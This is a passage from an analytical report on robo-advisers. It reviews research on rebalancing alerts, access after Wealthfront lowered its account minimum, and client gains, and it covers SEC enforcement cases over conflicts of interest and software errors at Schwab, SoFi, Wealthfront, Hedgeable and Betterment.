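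The researchers followed more than 14,000 subscribers until June 2021 and compared them with people who had started to sign up but then turned the service down. These people had shown the same initial interest, so they are a better comparison than savers who ignored the offer, but their decision to decline may still reflect a difference between the groups.

Subscribers paid more attention to their savings. They logged in 0.28 more times a month, compared with an average of one, and spent about four more minutes a month on the site. They also changed the mix of their funds more often, by 0.09 times a month compared with an average of 0.05. Some of this increase came from the initial move to the proposed portfolio, and much of the rest followed later recommendations. The number of changes savers made on their own initiative did not measurably rise or fall.

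Bianchi and Brière measured the effect of the alerts by comparing people who used the service with people who had declined it, after similar market movements. They used the rule that triggers alerts to work out when the second group would have received one. An alert raised the probability that a saver rebalanced that month by about 29 percentage points. It also brought the share of stocks about 4 percentage points closer to the target, from an average gap of 6.2 points at the time of the alert.

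People without the service tended to move away from their earlier mix when they rebalanced, possibly because they were chasing trends. But they had never agreed to keep that mix, and some may have had good reasons to change it. The result therefore shows that alerts helped subscribers keep to a plan, but not that everyone else was making a mistake.

In an interview for Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Bianchi compared the alerts to a fitness tracker that makes people notice their habits. He suggested that savers might learn from the alerts, but said it is still an open question whether they become better investors in the long term. The trading data support the idea that reminders work, but give less support to the idea that savers learn, because subscribers did not start to rebalance more often without a prompt.

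### What staying close to the plan was worth

Subscribers raised the share of stocks in their portfolios by 3 percentage points, from an average of 22%. Their annual returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points relative to those of people who had declined the service. To separate the effect of the new portfolio from that of later rebalancing, Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with people who had declined but already held nearly the portfolio the software proposed. Subscribers earned about 1.2 percentage points more a year than this group, so rebalancing seems to account for just under half of the gain.

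These figures probably overstate what savers can expect in the long run. Bianchi and Brière argue that the gain was not luck, because it remains when they estimate returns from each fund's exposure to broad market movements. But that estimate uses the actual market movements of those years, so it still depends on whether subscribers held more stocks when stocks did well. When the researchers assumed constant expected returns instead, the gain fell to between 0.5 and 1 percentage point a year, which is a more cautious guide to the future.

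They also calculated what subscribers would have earned if the software had rebalanced immediately after every alert. On average, savers lost very little by keeping control. The 2024 paper puts the loss at 0.025% a year in one place and 0.054% in another, or €2.50 to €5.40 a year on €10,000. But results varied widely. For the 1% of savers who lost most by keeping control, automatic rebalancing would have added at least 4.1% a year, while some other savers did much better than the software would have done.

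The average cost was small partly because the portfolios in these plans were cautious. If only about a quarter of someone's savings is in stocks, a delay in rebalancing affects a small part of the total. The same delay could cost more in a portfolio that is half stocks, so the French result does not show that keeping control costs every investor little.

### The money clients still managed themselves

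If clients learn from a robo-adviser, their other investments should improve too. Loos and colleagues could check this at the German bank because they could also see the investments that the robo-adviser did not manage.

| Change after joining | Whole portfolio | Money outside the robo-adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Share in risky assets | +9.5 percentage points | +2.1 points |
| Concentration score (lower is better) | −0.117 | −0.014 |
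| Share in index funds | +20.6 points | +1.3 points |
| German share of stock investments | −10.1 points | +1.0 point |
| Monthly turnover | +1.9 points | +1.0 point |

Although the robo-adviser had just recommended cheap index funds for part of customers' money, the share of such funds in the rest of their portfolios rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Most of the change in their portfolios therefore came from the part the robo-adviser had designed.

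The small improvements are only weak evidence that customers learned anything. Customers may have moved some investments into the robo-adviser and left others behind, which would change the remaining portfolio without any new decision about how to invest it. The lack of a larger effect also doesn't prove that they learned nothing, since some may have understood diversification but kept a separate account for picking stocks because they enjoyed it.

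Trading also rose at the German bank, from an average of 1.7 trades a month to 3.7. This is less worrying than the increase in India because more than half of the rise came from savings plans, which buy investments at regular intervals. Trades in individual stocks rose only from 0.3 to 0.4 a month. Loos and colleagues had not yet calculated whether the cost of the extra trades offset some of the benefits.

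### Time saved

Delegated management had a different effect on attention. Rossi and Utkus found that Vanguard clients spent about 90 more minutes on the company's website in the month they joined the hybrid adviser. Two months later the increase had disappeared, and over time clients spent about 30 minutes a month less than before, or six hours a year. They still checked their balances on the mobile app, but these visits became shorter.

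Rossi and Utkus value this time at "roughly $450 per year". They estimated the median client's income from wealth data, which gave an hourly wage of $72, or $431 for six hours. This assumes that clients still work and would value the time at their full wage. The average client was 64, so many had probably retired. For a client with $400,000, even the full $431 is less than two thirds of the additional $680 a year in fees.

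The time clients saved is a benefit, but it does not show whether they made fewer mistakes. Rossi and Utkus say clients "plausibly" avoided errors by trading less, which is reasonable because the software now made the trades. If so, delegation kept clients from acting on their biases, whether or not the biases themselves had changed. The British experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues supports this explanation, since people came much closer to the right portfolio when software carried out its own recommendations.

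In India, by contrast, the brokerage's clients logged in on about one more day a month and spent more time talking to human advisers after adopting the recommendation-only tool. This kind of service works only if clients are attentive, because they make each decision themselves.

### When markets fell

A market fall tests whether people will keep to a plan when it feels wrong. Suppose a French saver has €10,000, with 40% in stocks, and stocks fall by 25%. The stocks are now worth €3,000, or 33% of the remaining €9,000. To get back to 40%, the saver must buy another €600 of stocks just after they have fallen.

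According to Bianchi and Brière, the probability that savers rebalanced after an alert was 48% in normal times but 22.5% during the market falls of October to December 2018 and February to March 2020. Those who did rebalance were about as likely as usual to follow the software's recommendation, so the alerts failed mostly because savers did nothing rather than because they chose a different portfolio. A service with delegated management would have made the trade for them.

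The 2020 fall was also unusually short. Stock prices recovered within months, so savers who bought during the fall soon gained. In 2022 stocks and bonds fell together over much of the year, so rebalancing brought no such quick gain, and even the cautious part of a portfolio lost money. The French data end in June 2021, so they don't cover 2022 or the falls of 2025 and 2026.

Other evidence from 2020 concerns investors' feelings or results more than what they did. In a survey by the research firm Dalbar, reported in Financial Advisor's *Dalbar Study Signals Bright Future For Robos*, 94% of robo-adviser clients said they had remained positive or become more comfortable about investing after the crash, compared with 82% of traditional investors. But 66% of the robo-adviser clients wanted more suggestions for protecting their investments, compared with 48% of traditional investors. People who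 say they feel comfortable may still have sold when prices were lowest, and a survey of current clients excludes those who left.

The Minnesota Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks* (2024) reports research by a University of Minnesota professor that found robo-advisers can help newer investors calm their panic. The headline is about performance, but better performance in a downturn doesn't show that investors panicked less. A portfolio can lose less in a crash because it holds fewer stocks, even if its owner is just as frightened as other investors.

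Showing that clients stayed calm would require records of when they withdrew money. The French plans provide poor evidence of this because they generally lock savings in for five years or until retirement. Savers could move money into safer funds, but most could not take it out. The plan's rules, rather than the advice, may therefore have prevented withdrawals, the most damaging reaction.

Rossi and Utkus found that fewer than 5% of Vanguard's clients left each year. They related quitting to conditions when clients joined, not to what markets did afterwards. Clients who had more of their money in stocks when they joined were more likely to leave later. Interested investors were more likely to sign up when markets were volatile or when their own portfolios had done badly. Delegating the trades therefore did not remove emotion from investing altogether, because clients still decided when to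 join and when to leave.

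## Who was reached by automated advice, and who gained from it?

Robo-advisers made portfolio management available to people with modest savings, though not to people with almost none. Clients who had held few stocks or diversified poorly gained the most. But people who need advice often turn it down, and small accounts bring in so little revenue that several firms have closed their services.

### What happened when a robo-adviser cut its minimum

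In July 2015 Wealthfront cut the minimum deposit for a new account from $5,000 to $500. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo advisors and access to wealth management*, used the company's records to see who joined as a result. Wealthfront was then the largest American robo-adviser outside the traditional investment firms, and it offered no human advisers. The median American investor had $17,000 in liquid assets (here, bank deposits, investments and retirement accounts), so the old minimum was a serious barrier, equal to 30% of the total.

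The researchers grouped clients by where their liquid assets would place them in the American population. In the second and third fifths, where people had between $1,000 and $42,000, the cut raised the number of clients by 108%. This group made up about 31% of new clients, compared with 15% of existing ones. There was no such jump among richer people. People in the poorest fifth, for whom even $500 is more than half of their liquid assets, still did not sign up.

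Reher and Sokolinski use "middle class" for the group that grew, but they define it by savings rather than income, so it includes a well-paid 27-year-old who has just started saving.

The lower minimum is the best explanation for the increase. Sign-ups in the middle group rose in the month of the cut and had shown no separate trend before it. More than half of the group's existing clients had started with exactly $5,000, which suggests that many would have preferred to put in less, and most of the newcomers did start with less. Wealthfront also advertised on television that summer, but it spent more in richer areas, and heavier advertising did not measurably strengthen the middle group's response. Of all the new clients, 98% kept their accounts open and 71% added money later, although the data cover less than eight months after the change.

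This shows that a high minimum kept out people who wanted the service. It doesn't show that robo-advice turns non-investors into investors, because many of these clients already owned stocks. In the British experiment described earlier, Lambrecht and colleagues found that almost 80% of the people invited took part, whether or not they had been promised help from software. But the software later affected how many of them invested. By the final week, 38% of those investing alone held only cash, compared with 25% of those who received recommendations and 0.4% of those whose software carried out the recommendations.

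### How much the new clients gained

Reher and Sokolinski estimated whether joining left people better off by using pairs of real and proposed portfolios from Wealthfront's free online tool, which Reher and Sun had used earlier. They kept only the portfolios that people managed without an adviser. The proposed portfolios had expected returns about 2 percentage points higher than the real ones and idiosyncratic volatility 11 percentage points lower.

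They then put these differences into a model of a person's financial life. Each year until retirement, a simulated person earns an uncertain wage, decides how much to spend, and divides the rest between cash and a portfolio. The person can manage the portfolio alone or, if they have enough to meet the account minimum, let the robo-adviser manage it. The researchers solved the model with the old minimum of $5,000 and again with the new minimum of $500. They measured the welfare gain as the permanent percentage increase in yearly spending that would make a person under the old minimum as well off as under the new one.

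New middle-class clients gained the equivalent of 0.77% of their yearly spending, or about $308 a year for someone who spends $40,000. The paper calls this gain moderate.

An earlier draft, *Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2022), reported a gain of 2% and attributed 65% of it to better diversification. The published paper recalculates the gain after changing one part of the comparison at a time, rather than dividing it into shares.

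| Comparison | Welfare gain |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.77% |
| Robo-adviser diversifies no better than the client did | 0.23% |
| Robo-adviser provides no more exposure to bonds than the client had | 0.20% |
| Robo-adviser does not adjust the portfolio for age | 0.34% |
| Robo-adviser does not adjust the portfolio for wealth | 0.37% |
| Client would otherwise have held an American stock index fund | 0.72% |
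| Client would otherwise have held a target-date fund | 0.23% |

Diversification still matters as much as almost anything else in the table. Removing it lowers the 0.77-point gain by 0.54 points, and removing the extra bonds lowers it by 0.57. These reductions add up to more than the whole gain because each advantage makes the others more valuable, so no single percentage of the gain can be credited to diversification.

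A typical client would have received roughly 70% of the benefit of automated advice by buying a target-date fund, a single fund that shifts from stocks to bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches. The last row of the table shows that someone who would otherwise have owned such a fund gained only 0.23%, though the calculation ignores the fund's own $1,000 minimum. This result weakens Reher and Sokolinski's argument that clients value sophisticated features they struggle to reproduce alone, such as a portfolio that adjusts to both age and wealth.

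The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that bonds will reward investors as they did on average between 1960 and 2017, a period that includes decades in which falling interest rates pushed up bond prices. This assumption is why even the owner of a well-diversified stock fund appears to gain 0.72%. If bonds do worse in future, the gain will be smaller.

New clients over 55 gained most, at 1.68%. Those under 35 gained 0.58%, because most young people would soon have saved enough to join anyway. In the model, a 25-year-old who cannot yet join under the old minimum stays out for about 3% of their remaining working life, and a 55-year-old for about half of it. Poorer clients also gained more, with 1.21% in the second-poorest fifth of the population and 0.52% in the middle fifth.

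### Which Vanguard clients gained most

Vanguard's clients were much richer, and their holdings before joining predicted their gains far better than their demographics did. Rossi and Utkus used boosted regression trees to predict how much each client's Sharpe ratio would rise, based on 14 characteristics. This method combines thousands of simple decision rules and can detect nonlinear relationships. The share of wealth in stocks accounted for 78% of the characteristics' combined influence on the predictions. The shares in cash, mutual funds, foreign funds and index funds accounted for nearly all the rest, and age and sex had little influence.

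Clients with little in stocks, few foreign funds and few index funds gained the most. For those with no stocks, the Sharpe ratio rose by almost 0.3, a very large change compared with the average of 0.33 before joining. The improvement was much smaller for people who already had 10% in stocks.

Part of this pattern arises because the researchers estimated expected returns from how closely investments moved with the world stock market. Someone without stocks therefore starts with a Sharpe ratio near zero, and almost any portfolio that includes stocks will raise it. Clients who had owned little except stocks took less risk after joining, but their expected returns also fell, so their ratios rose less. The measure also doesn't account for why people avoided stocks, so a client who was keeping cash to buy a house the next year would count among those who gained the most.

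### Did the people who needed advice take it?

Rossi and Utkus conclude that the investors who benefit most are also more likely to join and to stay. Among people who had begun to sign up, those who held few stocks, few foreign funds, a lot of cash, or funds with high fees were more likely to finish. Investors whose fund fees were one standard deviation higher were 3.5 percentage points more likely to join. But everything the researchers measured, including market conditions and appointments with advisers, together explained only about 4% of the variation in who joined.

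There is less evidence about which clients stayed. Those who had held fewer stocks were less likely to leave, as were those who had paid higher fund fees, but having few foreign funds made no measurable difference.

A German field study, *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012), found the opposite pattern. A large brokerage offered free advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers. Only about 5% accepted, and those who most needed the advice were least likely to take it. *Good Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2011), the researchers' summary of the study, reports that those who accepted were more likely to be male, older, wealthier and financially sophisticated, while customers whose investments had done worst were less likely to accept.

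The advice was sound. Portfolio software produced it, the brokerage earned no commission on it, and following it would have cut German stocks from 52% to 31% of customers' stock holdings. Yet most customers who accepted the offer did not follow the recommendations at all, and more than a third traded against them.

The two studies can both be right because they cover different groups of people. The Vanguard comparison includes only people already interested in advice, while the German study also includes those who ignored the brokerage's email and phone call. Needing help may make an interested person more likely to sign up, even though most people who need help never look for it.

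The services also required different amounts of effort. Vanguard's software made the trades, while the German customers had to make their own and, to follow the advice, would have had to replace an average of 75% of their portfolios. *Good Financial Advice* suggests that this may have put people off, though it adds that these customers already turned over 70% of their portfolios each year.

### What a simulated adviser would have earned

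*Artificial Intelligence Alter Egos* (D'Hondt, De Winne and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of who accepts advice by simulating an adviser for each of 20,622 clients of a Belgian online brokerage, using their records from 2003 to 2012. Each client's "alter ego" was an algorithm that chose a new portfolio every quarter. It could hold cash and any stock or exchange-traded fund (a fund that trades like a share) that the client had owned in the previous two years.

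Simple algorithms, such as one that split the money equally, did about as well as the real investors. An algorithm that used machine learning to forecast returns did better, by 3.37 percentage points a year for the median investor. The table shows the median advantage by group.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 3.29 points | 5.14 points |
| Income | 4.13 points | 2.76 points |
| Education | 2.83 points | 3.46 points |

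D'Hondt and colleagues conclude that cautious investors and those with low incomes would gain most. The difference by risk aversion is statistically clear, but the gap between income groups could be due to chance. Even the result for cautious investors is hard to interpret, because the algorithm used the same risk setting for everyone and the comparison does not adjust returns for risk.

A simulated gain is weaker evidence than a real one, mainly because nobody had to keep following the advice when it did worse. Before the financial crisis, the median investor earned 9.3% a year and the median simulated alter ego earned 4.2%. During the crisis, the median investor lost 29% a year, while the median alter ego held cash and lost nothing. Afterwards, the investors did better again. A real client would have had to accept lower returns for almost five years before the algorithm helped, and many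 would probably have left.

The whole advantage therefore comes from a single event, and the researchers chose their algorithms knowing that it had happened. They left out trading costs, which they argue understates the gain because the alter egos traded less often than people did, but they also left out any adviser's fee. The Belgian algorithm tries to time the market, while a typical robo-adviser holds index funds and stays invested through a crash, so the results are little evidence of what such a service would have achieved.

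### What clients want from a human

Vanguard's clients stayed longer when they had more contact with human advisers. After four years, 76% of clients with up to $500,000 in the service, who had no adviser of their own, were still using it. The figure was 83% for clients with $500,000 to $1 million, who had their own adviser, and almost 90% for those with $1 million to $5 million, who had a more experienced adviser. Rossi and Utkus see this as a sign that the human part of the service matters, but richer clients may stay longer for other reasons.

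Rossi's *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors* (2023) presented a better test, from joint work with Fiona Greig, Utkus and others. Vanguard matched clients with more than $500,000 to advisers based on when both were available, so the match was largely random. The researchers divided the advisers into two groups by how well they had kept their other clients. Among clients of the advisers who kept fewer, about 37 in 10,000 left in a month after a market rise and about 50 in a month after a fall. Among clients of the advisers who kept more, the figures were about 28 and 30.

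The advisers who were better at keeping clients therefore prevented nearly all the extra departures after bad months. Returns did not measurably depend on which adviser a client had, so they do not explain why these clients stayed. Rossi suggests that lasting discomfort with using an algorithm and uncertainty about its quality put people off more than a belief that it performs badly. The Pension Research Council's *The Future of Financial Advice* similarly reports that clients value an adviser's ability to explain complex ideas, and that software cannot fully replace emotional support.

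These results compare some human advisers with others, so they do not show how many clients would leave a service without human advisers. Vanguard also benefits from keeping clients whether or not the clients do. But in a field experiment at a European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, found that automated advice was no worse when a banker had the final say.

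### Why services closed

Small accounts bring in little money. Wealthfront charged nothing on accounts below $10,000 and 0.25% a year on larger ones, so it earned $50 a year from a $20,000 account. Most of its less wealthy clients paid no management fee, so Wealthfront earned almost nothing from the people who gained from the lower minimum.

Finding clients was also expensive. Wealthfront managed about $2.4 billion in 2015, and a 0.25% fee on all of it would have come to $6 million a year. According to data in Reher and Sokolinski, it spent $3 million on advertising in a single month just before it cut the minimum. The cut raised the total number of clients by only 13%. Wealthfront described the cut as a bet that less wealthy customers would eventually have enough money to become profitable.

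Charging small clients more does not solve the problem. Betterment had no minimum in 2015, but it charged $3 a month on accounts below $10,000 unless the client deposited $100 a month automatically. On a $500 account, that fee came to 7.2% a year, far more than better diversification is likely to be worth.

A company with many rich customers is in a stronger position. Vanguard's fee of 30 basis points brings in $1,200 a year from a client with $400,000. Vanguard could also offer the service to people who already invested with it. It can afford to give a personal adviser to clients with $500,000 or more, who pay at least $1,500 a year.

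Charles Schwab closed its hybrid service in early 2026, after JPMorgan, UBS and U.S. Bank had closed their robo-advisers. Perhaps the advice was not good enough. A target-date fund offers many of the same benefits, most of the German customers ignored free advice, and even satisfied clients seem to want a person to talk to when markets fall.

The advice may also have been useful but earned its providers too little. Clients' portfolios generally improved in the American and German studies, and few clients left Vanguard's service. The industry as a whole did not shrink either. The five largest American robo-advisers managed $30.4 billion in 2015 and $283 billion in 2020, according to Reher and Sokolinski, although some of that growth came from rising markets and transfers from the firms' other services. Lambrecht and colleagues cite an estimate of almost $2 trillion for all providers in 2025.

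Low revenue therefore seems a more likely cause of the closures than bad advice, but none of these studies examined the services that Schwab, JPMorgan, UBS and U.S. Bank closed, and those services may have given worse advice than Vanguard's or Wealthfront's. Whatever their cause, closures make the benefits of robo-advice less certain, because the estimated gain of 0.77% assumes that the service lasts for the client's whole working life. A client whose service closes after a few years must find another or go back to investing alone.

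## What conflicts of interest did robo-advisers bring?

Robo-advisers mostly avoided sales commissions, but some of their owners found other ways to profit at clients' expense. An adviser has a conflict of interest when it can gain from a choice that is not the best one for the client. A firm that charges little or nothing for advice has a strong reason to earn money from its clients in less visible ways.

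The largest case concerns Charles Schwab, an American brokerage that also owns a bank. In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers and brokers.

### How a free service made money

Schwab launched its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, in March 2015 and advertised that it had no advisory or hidden fees. It worked much like Anna's service, except that every portfolio had to contain cash. Each model portfolio had a fixed share of cash, ranging from 6% to 29.4%, according to ThinkAdvisor (2022), which quotes the SEC's order.

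The cash went to Schwab's own bank. The bank lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid clients, as the SEC explained in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Holding some cash is not improper, but the SEC found that Schwab had set the amounts in advance so that the bank would earn at least a minimum revenue.

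From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab instead told clients in its required disclosures that the cash was the result of a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and that the service would seek "optimal return[s]". Schwab's own data showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would make clients less money for the same amount of risk. Its internal models showed that when assets such as stocks did better than cash, the cash would reduce returns by about as much as an advisory fee. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's head of enforcement, said the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

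About $52 million of the settlement was repayment of improper gains with interest, and $135 million was a penalty. The money was to go to harmed clients. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings, and it agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its disclosures and advertising. The financial planner Michael Kitces, quoted by ThinkAdvisor, calculated that a robo-adviser charging 0.25% would need to manage about $75 billion for a year to collect the full settlement amount in fees.

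The SEC charged Schwab over what it had told clients about the cash and what it had left out. The settlement did not establish that the portfolios themselves were unlawful. Six days before the settlement, a judge in California had dismissed a class action that accused Schwab of breaching its fiduciary duty by putting too much of clients' money in cash.

### What the cash could cost

Cash drag is the return a portfolio loses because part of it is in cash. Suppose 12% of Anna's $10,000 were in cash that paid 0.5% a year, while an equally safe investment, such as a fund of short-term government debt, paid 5%. Her $1,200 would earn $6 instead of $60. The missing $54 is 0.54% of her whole portfolio, more than twice the 0.25% a typical robo-adviser charges. At the same interest rates, a 6% cash share would cost her 0.27% a year, and a 29.4% share would cost 1.32%.

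These rates are only an illustration. Short-term American interest rates were far below 5% between 2015 and 2018, so clients lost less then compared with holding an equally safe investment. Clients also missed the higher returns of stocks and bonds, but part of that difference came from taking less risk.

The drag on returns never appears on a bill, so someone who compared Schwab's advisory fee of zero with a rival's 0.25% would naturally have concluded that Schwab was cheaper.

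### Schwab's defence

David Koenig, a vice president at one of the subsidiaries that later settled, argued in InvestmentNews' *Charles Schwab makes its case for using cash in its automated portfolios* (2015) that cash steadies a portfolio, keeps its face value when other safe assets fall, and reassures investors who hate losses. By Koenig's count, cash had no months of negative returns between 1990 and 2014, while Treasury debt maturing in less than a year had 32 and debt maturing in one to three years had 61.

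Koenig also objected to critics who assumed that the cash would otherwise have earned as much as the rest of the portfolio. Moving it into stocks would increase the client's risk, so the fair comparison is with another safe investment. Schwab expected a fund of Treasury debt maturing in less than a year to return 0.19% a year more than cash, but such a fund charged about 0.15%. The remaining 0.04%, earned on 12% of a portfolio, would add about 0.005% a year to the total return. A client who paid a rival's 0.25% advisory fee to get that gain would be about 0.25% a year worse off.

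The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only while cash pays nearly as much as Treasury debt. For a portfolio with 12% in cash, Schwab's service stops being the better deal once the Treasury fund's return, before its charge, is about 2.2 percentage points higher than the cash's. In Anna's example the gap is 4.5 points, so she would earn about 0.27% a year less with the free service than with the rival, even after paying the rival's charges for advice and its fund.

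The point about risk is also a fair reply to the critics' cruder calculations, but it doesn't answer the SEC, which relied on Schwab's own comparison at the same level of risk. An adviser can replace cash with bonds without adding risk by also replacing some stocks with bonds. Koenig did not mention what Schwab's bank earned. Cash may well belong in a portfolio, but an adviser shouldn't base the amount on its bank's revenue.

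After the settlement, Schwab described the trade-off more directly. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures*, the company said it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding part of their money in cash. An informed client might reasonably accept that exchange, but Schwab did not describe it that way to clients from 2015 to 2018. Schwab also said the SEC's order acknowledged that the company had addressed these matters years before.

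The interest paid on the cash now limits how much it reduces a client's returns. According to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program*, the bank sets the rate each month to match the yield of a Schwab government money fund, a very safe fund of short-term debt. From June 1, 2026 the rate was 3.21%, so $1,200 would earn about $39 a year. A client therefore earns almost as much as they would by holding the money fund directly.

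The conflict is smaller but remains. The portfolios must still include cash, the bank still earns income from it, and the bank can change how it sets the rate on 30 days' notice to Schwab.

### Where a conflict can enter the software

Schwab's conflict of interest came from one number in each model portfolio. Other parts of an automated service can favour the firm just as easily, even if the calculations are correct.

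The software can choose only from the investments on the firm's product menu. In *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), the SEC pointed out that firms have an incentive to favour their own products and those of companies that share revenue with them. Suppose the only American stock fund Anna's service offers is its own, which charges 20 basis points a year, while an outside fund with the same shares charges 5. Even if the software finds the best mix of the funds on its menu, Anna pays $6.75 a year more on her $4,500 than she would in the outside fund.

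On April 12, 2019, the robo-adviser SoFi Wealth sold outside funds in about 20,000 client accounts and put the proceeds into two funds that its parent company had just launched. According to the SEC (2021), SoFi did not tell clients that it preferred its own funds, that the purchases would help market its brand, or that it was using their money to make the new funds larger and easier to trade. It also ignored taxes when it made the sales, and many clients faced tax consequences as a result. SoFi paid a $300,000 penalty, or about $15 per account, without admitting or denying the findings.

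A firm that offers both brokerage and advisory accounts may steer people towards whichever earns it more. Even a plain percentage fee gives a firm an incentive to bring in more money, as the SEC noted, using 401(k) savings as an example. If Anna follows the software's suggestion to move $50,000 out of her workplace plan, a service that charges 0.25% gains $125 a year, even if the plan was cheaper and better for her.

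Order routing is the choice of where to send a client's trades. Some brokers take payments from trading firms in return for sending them orders, so they might not send each order where the client would get the best price. The losses add up for someone who trades every day, but they matter less for a long-term portfolio of index funds, where trades are rare. If Anna got a price 0.02% worse when she sold her $855 of American stocks, she would lose 17 cents.

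Prompts to act create a similar problem when a broker earns a commission on each trade. The Indian portfolio optimiser increased the trading fees that diversified clients paid without improving their average performance. Prompts can also help clients, as the alerts in the French savings plans did. The danger is greater when a firm automatically tests thousands of messages and keeps those that lead to the most trades or deposits. The software can then end up exploiting clients without anyone instructing it to, because it can learn which messages make money for the firm without measuring whether they help clients.

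Conflicts can also affect which adviser a person chooses. From mid-2014 to mid-2015, Wealthfront paid bloggers about $97,000 for client referrals, based on how much each client deposited. The SEC found in 2018 that Wealthfront had not made the required disclosures (*In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC*). Wealthfront had also republished praise on Twitter from its own employees and investors without mentioning their financial interest.

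### Errors and false claims

Software can also fail clients through errors that don't benefit the firm. Engineers can find these errors by testing whether the software does what they designed it to do. Conflicts need a different remedy, because software built around a conflict of interest may pass that test.

Two of the main cases concern tax-loss harvesting, which does not work if the client buys substantially the same investment within 30 days (a wash sale). From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts for trades that might cause a wash sale, but it had never programmed its software to do that.

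At least 31% of the accounts that used the feature had wash sales. Most of these clients probably lost little, because wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the losses Wealthfront harvested between 2014 and 2016, and a wash sale usually postpones the tax benefit instead of destroying it. Wealthfront agreed to pay $250,000 to settle the case, which also covered the bloggers and the republished praise.

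The SEC (2018) announced its first two cases against robo-advisers on the same day, one against Wealthfront and the other against Hedgeable, a small firm that had compared its clients' returns with those of two competitors. Hedgeable had included less than 4% of its client accounts, and those had done better than average. Its figures for the competitors did not come from their actual trading models. Hedgeable paid $80,000 over this false claim about performance.

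Betterment's failures were more varied. The SEC described them in *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023). The averages in the table come from dividing the SEC's figures.

| Problem | Clients or accounts that lost tax benefits | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software checked accounts every second trading day, not daily | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | About $76 |
| Undisclosed limits for clients who combined two types of portfolio | At least 3,200 | $1 million | About $310 |
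| Coding errors turned tax-loss harvesting off | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,600 |

Betterment made the checks less frequent in January 2016 because of constraints on trading volume. It did not analyse how this would affect clients, and it kept promising daily checks in some of its marketing until 2019. The limits in the second row were sensible because they prevented wash sales between a client's two portfolios, but Betterment failed to tell clients that combining portfolios could reduce their tax savings.

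The coding errors did the most damage per account and lasted more than two and a half years. Betterment learned of one from a client and of the other from an outside adviser who asked why there had been so little tax-loss harvesting. This is a particular weakness of delegated management, because clients are much less likely to notice that a useful trade never happened than to notice a strange one.

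The SEC (2023) announced that Betterment had agreed to pay $9 million, more than twice the estimated loss, for distribution to affected clients. Betterment neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to PLANADVISER, the company replied that the problem involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested since 2014 and that the median payment would be under $100. That median fits the table, where most of the affected clients are in the first row, but several hundred people lost far more.

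None of the three problems seems to have begun as a way to make money from clients. But an error can create a conflict once a company discovers it, because the company saves money if clients underestimate their losses. Betterment knew that one coding error had lasted nearly three years, yet it told clients only that they might have missed some opportunities in 2018. It gave some of them partial compensation for that year and nothing for 2016 and 2017.

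Automation spreads errors and conflicts to many clients, but it can also make evidence of them easier to find. Researchers had to send actors to human advisers in Boston to see how the advisers treated clients, whereas one set of model portfolios showed how much cash Schwab's clients held. But this depends on the firm keeping good records. Betterment could not tell the SEC, when asked, which clients had turned on tax-loss harvesting at certain times.

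### The 2023 proposal on conflicts in technology

In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules aimed at conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and advisers use with investors. The commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to two, according to ICI, the fund industry's trade association. The SEC's main argument was that software reaches many people quickly, so a conflict in it could harm more investors than a conflicted human adviser could.

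The SEC (2023) described a process in which a firm would examine its technology for conflicts of interest and decide whether any put the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests. The firm would have to eliminate any such conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosing it would not be enough. The firm would also need written procedures and records.

Schwab's cash allocations are a useful test of the proposal. A minimum revenue target for Schwab's bank influenced the size of each allocation, so there was clearly a conflict to examine. Under the proposal, Schwab could not have solved the problem by improving the disclosure in its brochure. It would have had to stop using the revenue target or cancel out its effect, perhaps by paying clients a market rate on the cash.

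The proposal covered any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Hester Peirce, one of the commissioners who voted against it, objected in *Through the Looking Glass* (2023) that this could include spreadsheets and mathematical formulas. In *SEC's New Rules on Use of Data Analytics*, the lawyers Callcott, Baris and Kleiman also found the definition much broader than what most people would call predictive analytics.

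This criticism was correct, since the SEC gave a spreadsheet as an example of the technology it meant to cover. But a rule limited to advanced AI might have missed the most expensive case on record, because Schwab's conflict required only a fixed percentage of cash in each portfolio and no machine learning.

American securities law largely assumes that investors can make their own decisions if firms tell them the truth. Peirce's deeper objection was that the proposal rejected this idea. The SEC replied in the proposal that one long disclosure could not describe conflicts that change as software adapts to each investor. The survey cited by D'Acunto and Rossi gives the SEC some support, because most clients in it did not know how much they paid for advice. Still, disclosure works better for a fixed conflict like Schwab's than for software that keeps changing. A short statement that Schwab's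 bank profited from the cash, with its likely cost in dollars, would have been easy to understand.

Gary Gensler, then the SEC chair, thought the proposal differed less from existing law than critics claimed. The Jim Hamilton Blog (2023) quotes him as saying that brokers and advisers already "cannot address these conflicts of interest through disclosure alone". They must still put the investor's interests first after disclosing a conflict. If that is right, much of what the proposal added was a duty to search software for conflicts, test it and document the results.

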